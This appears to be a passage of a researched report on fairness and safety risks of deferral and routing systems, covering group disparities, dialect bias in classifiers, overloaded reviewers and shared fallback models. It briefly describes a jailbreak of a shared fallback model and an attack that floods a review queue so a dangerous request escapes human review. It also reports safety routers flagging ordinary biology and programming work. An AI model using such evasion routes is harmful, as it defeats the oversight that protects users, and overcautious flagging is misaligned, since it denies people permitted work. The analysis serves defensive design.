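A system that declines uncertain cases can leave some groups worse off. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five collections of images and text, then had them decline the cases they were least confident about. Average accuracy rose on all five, but unequally across groups. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On a collection of celebrity photos, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier declined more cases.

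The cause was a reliance on misleading clues. Patients with fluid around a lung are often treated with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube and then confidently overlook the fluid in untreated patients. Suppose that, out of 100 untreated patients, it gets 60 right with low confidence and the rest wrong with high confidence. If it declines the 30 least certain cases, it gets only 30 of the remaining 70 right, and accuracy falls from 60% to 43%. A cascade that passes on only the cases its cheap model is unsure about would likewise leave these errors with that model.

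Jones and colleagues largely solved the problem by training classifiers to have similar accuracy in every group before they declined anything. Declining uncertain cases then helped every group. This method requires a group label for each training example, which a service may not know or may have good reasons not to record.

Deferral can work better than declining. In one set of tests by Madras and colleagues, systems that declined without considering who would receive the case did little better than systems that never declined. Learning to defer helped more, mainly by making decisions fairer, and the benefit was larger for systems that deferred often.

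A fair model and a fair expert don't necessarily make a fair system, as *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) points out. Suppose two groups each send 50 short and 50 long requests, and the router sends the long ones to an expert.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on short requests | 0 | 20 |
| Model's errors on long requests | 20 | 0 |
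| Expert's errors on short requests | 20 | 0 |
| Expert's errors on long requests | 0 | 20 |
| Errors after routing | 0 | 40 |

The model and the expert each have a 20% error rate in both groups, but the routed system has a 0% error rate in one group and 40% in the other. Charusaie and Samadi therefore choose the model and the deferral rule together, with limits on the gap between groups and on the share of cases deferred. On two standard datasets about criminal records and income, their method came closer to meeting fairness limits than earlier methods did.

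### Errors that follow how people write

A router can treat people differently without any information about who they are. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, built a router that sends shorter texts to weaker models. People learning English often leave out words such as "the", which makes their sentences shorter. Among 37,704 pairs of learners' sentences and corrected versions, the router sent the original to a weaker model than the corrected version in 1,272 pairs and to a stronger one in 474. In about 95% of pairs, both versions went to the same model.

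Koul found no significant loss of accuracy from these routing decisions, although the test used short questions of similar length, which may have hidden a loss. The models themselves caused a larger gap in accuracy between dialects. Claude Opus answered 60.2% of questions correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English. A router that sent every question to the strongest model would leave that gap in place.

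Safety classifiers can also respond to dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research in which classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts at a rate 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English, and another missed slightly more harmful prompts in dialect.

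A safety router that relied on such a classifier would send more of these users' harmless requests to its fallback model. If that model is weaker, these users would get worse help because of how they write. Moslem and Kelleher predict that if difficult requests come disproportionately from people who write in underrepresented languages or non-standard styles, cost-saving routers could create similar gaps without anyone intending it.

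### One fallback for the riskiest requests

The detector in the earlier example flagged 95 of the 100 harmful requests among a million. If every flagged request goes to one fallback model, that model answers about 1% of all requests but 95% of the harmful ones. If someone then discovers a jailbreak that makes the fallback comply every time, all 95 harmful requests succeed, whereas about 50 would if the service split its traffic evenly between two models and only one had the flaw. The service's overall harm rate would still be only about 0.01%, so the operator could miss the problem unless it measured the fallback separately.

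Several models may also share a fallback. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was rerouting offensive hacking requests from two Fable models and two newer Opus models to Opus 4.8, so a weakness in Opus 4.8 could affect users of all four. But a single fallback is easier to test and repair, and a flaw in it does less damage if the model can add little to what an attacker already knows. The tests should include the hardest requests, since in Bhatti and Vaddina's data, deferral did the most damage on requests that most models failed.

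### Overloaded reviewers

When requests are routed to a person, the number of cases matters as well as their difficulty. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes platforms that use fixed thresholds to decide which posts to send for human review. A fixed threshold selects the same posts whether the queue is empty or full. Reviews also help train the classifier, so a backlog delays its improvement.

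*To Defer or Not to Defer?* shows that the best threshold rises with the backlog. In a simplified version, suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer, 1 for a review, and 0.1 for each hour of waiting. If reviewers finish one case every two hours, a new case waits about two hours for each case ahead of it.

| Cases waiting | Cost of deferring | Defer if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
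| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 50% |
| 45 | 10 | 100%, so never |

The full rule also counts the delay each case causes for later ones. Under either version, a request with a 40% chance of error goes to a reviewer when the queue is short but stays with the model when it is long. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the queue with borderline requests before sending a dangerous one. Weighting severe errors much more heavily would keep the threshold low for dangerous requests, but a full queue can't accept them. An operator could reserve some places for them.

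Deferral also determines what the system learns, because it gets feedback only on answers that a reviewer checks. If a few early successes lead it to overestimate the model's accuracy on one kind of request, it may stop deferring those requests and never correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm avoids this by assuming low accuracy until it has enough reviews. Its simulations assume that reviewers are always right.

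Real reviewers make mistakes, and their error rates differ. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) notes that the usual deferral rule would send every case to a single analyst if that analyst was better than everyone else. Its method instead chooses all the assignments together. Suppose two analysts can take one case each. Analyst A has a 5% chance of error on the first case and 10% on the second, and analyst B has 10% and 50%. Giving the first case to A, who is better at it, leaves the second to B, and the expected number of errors is 0.55. Swapping the cases lowers it to 0.20. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

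Alves and colleagues also warn against joint training, because a model can learn to neglect difficult cases and leave them to reviewers. When the reviewers are absent, the model has to answer those cases itself.

Overwork can make reviewers less accurate too. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) includes this decline in its deferral rule. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% error rate when given 100 cases but a 15% error rate when given 200. Sending all 200 to the reviewer leads to 30 errors. If the model handles the second hundred instead, with a 10% error rate, the total falls to 15.

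### Which harms have appeared in deployed routers

The harm most clearly documented in deployed routers is false alarms concentrated in particular occupations. Fable 5's launch safeguards sent most biology requests to an Opus model, and Codex users reported repeated flags on ordinary programming work such as login code. Evidence for the other harms comes from experiments, simulations or reasoning about how routers work.

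| Harm | Evidence | Status for deployed safety routers |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms concentrated in an occupation | Anthropic's disclosures and users' reports | Observed |
| Models failing on the same requests | Tests of models outside a live service | Predicted |
| More false alarms for some dialects | Tests of classifiers and filters | Predicted |
| Wider gaps between groups after declining or deferring | Experiments with classifiers | Predicted |
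| Widespread harm from a flaw in a shared fallback | Reasoning from the design | Predicted |
| Risky requests left with the model when reviewers are busy | Mathematical models and simulations | Predicted |

Public reports are more likely to reveal harms that users can see. A biologist can see a notice that Fable has switched models, but only the operator has the records to check whether a full review queue kept a risky request with the original model.
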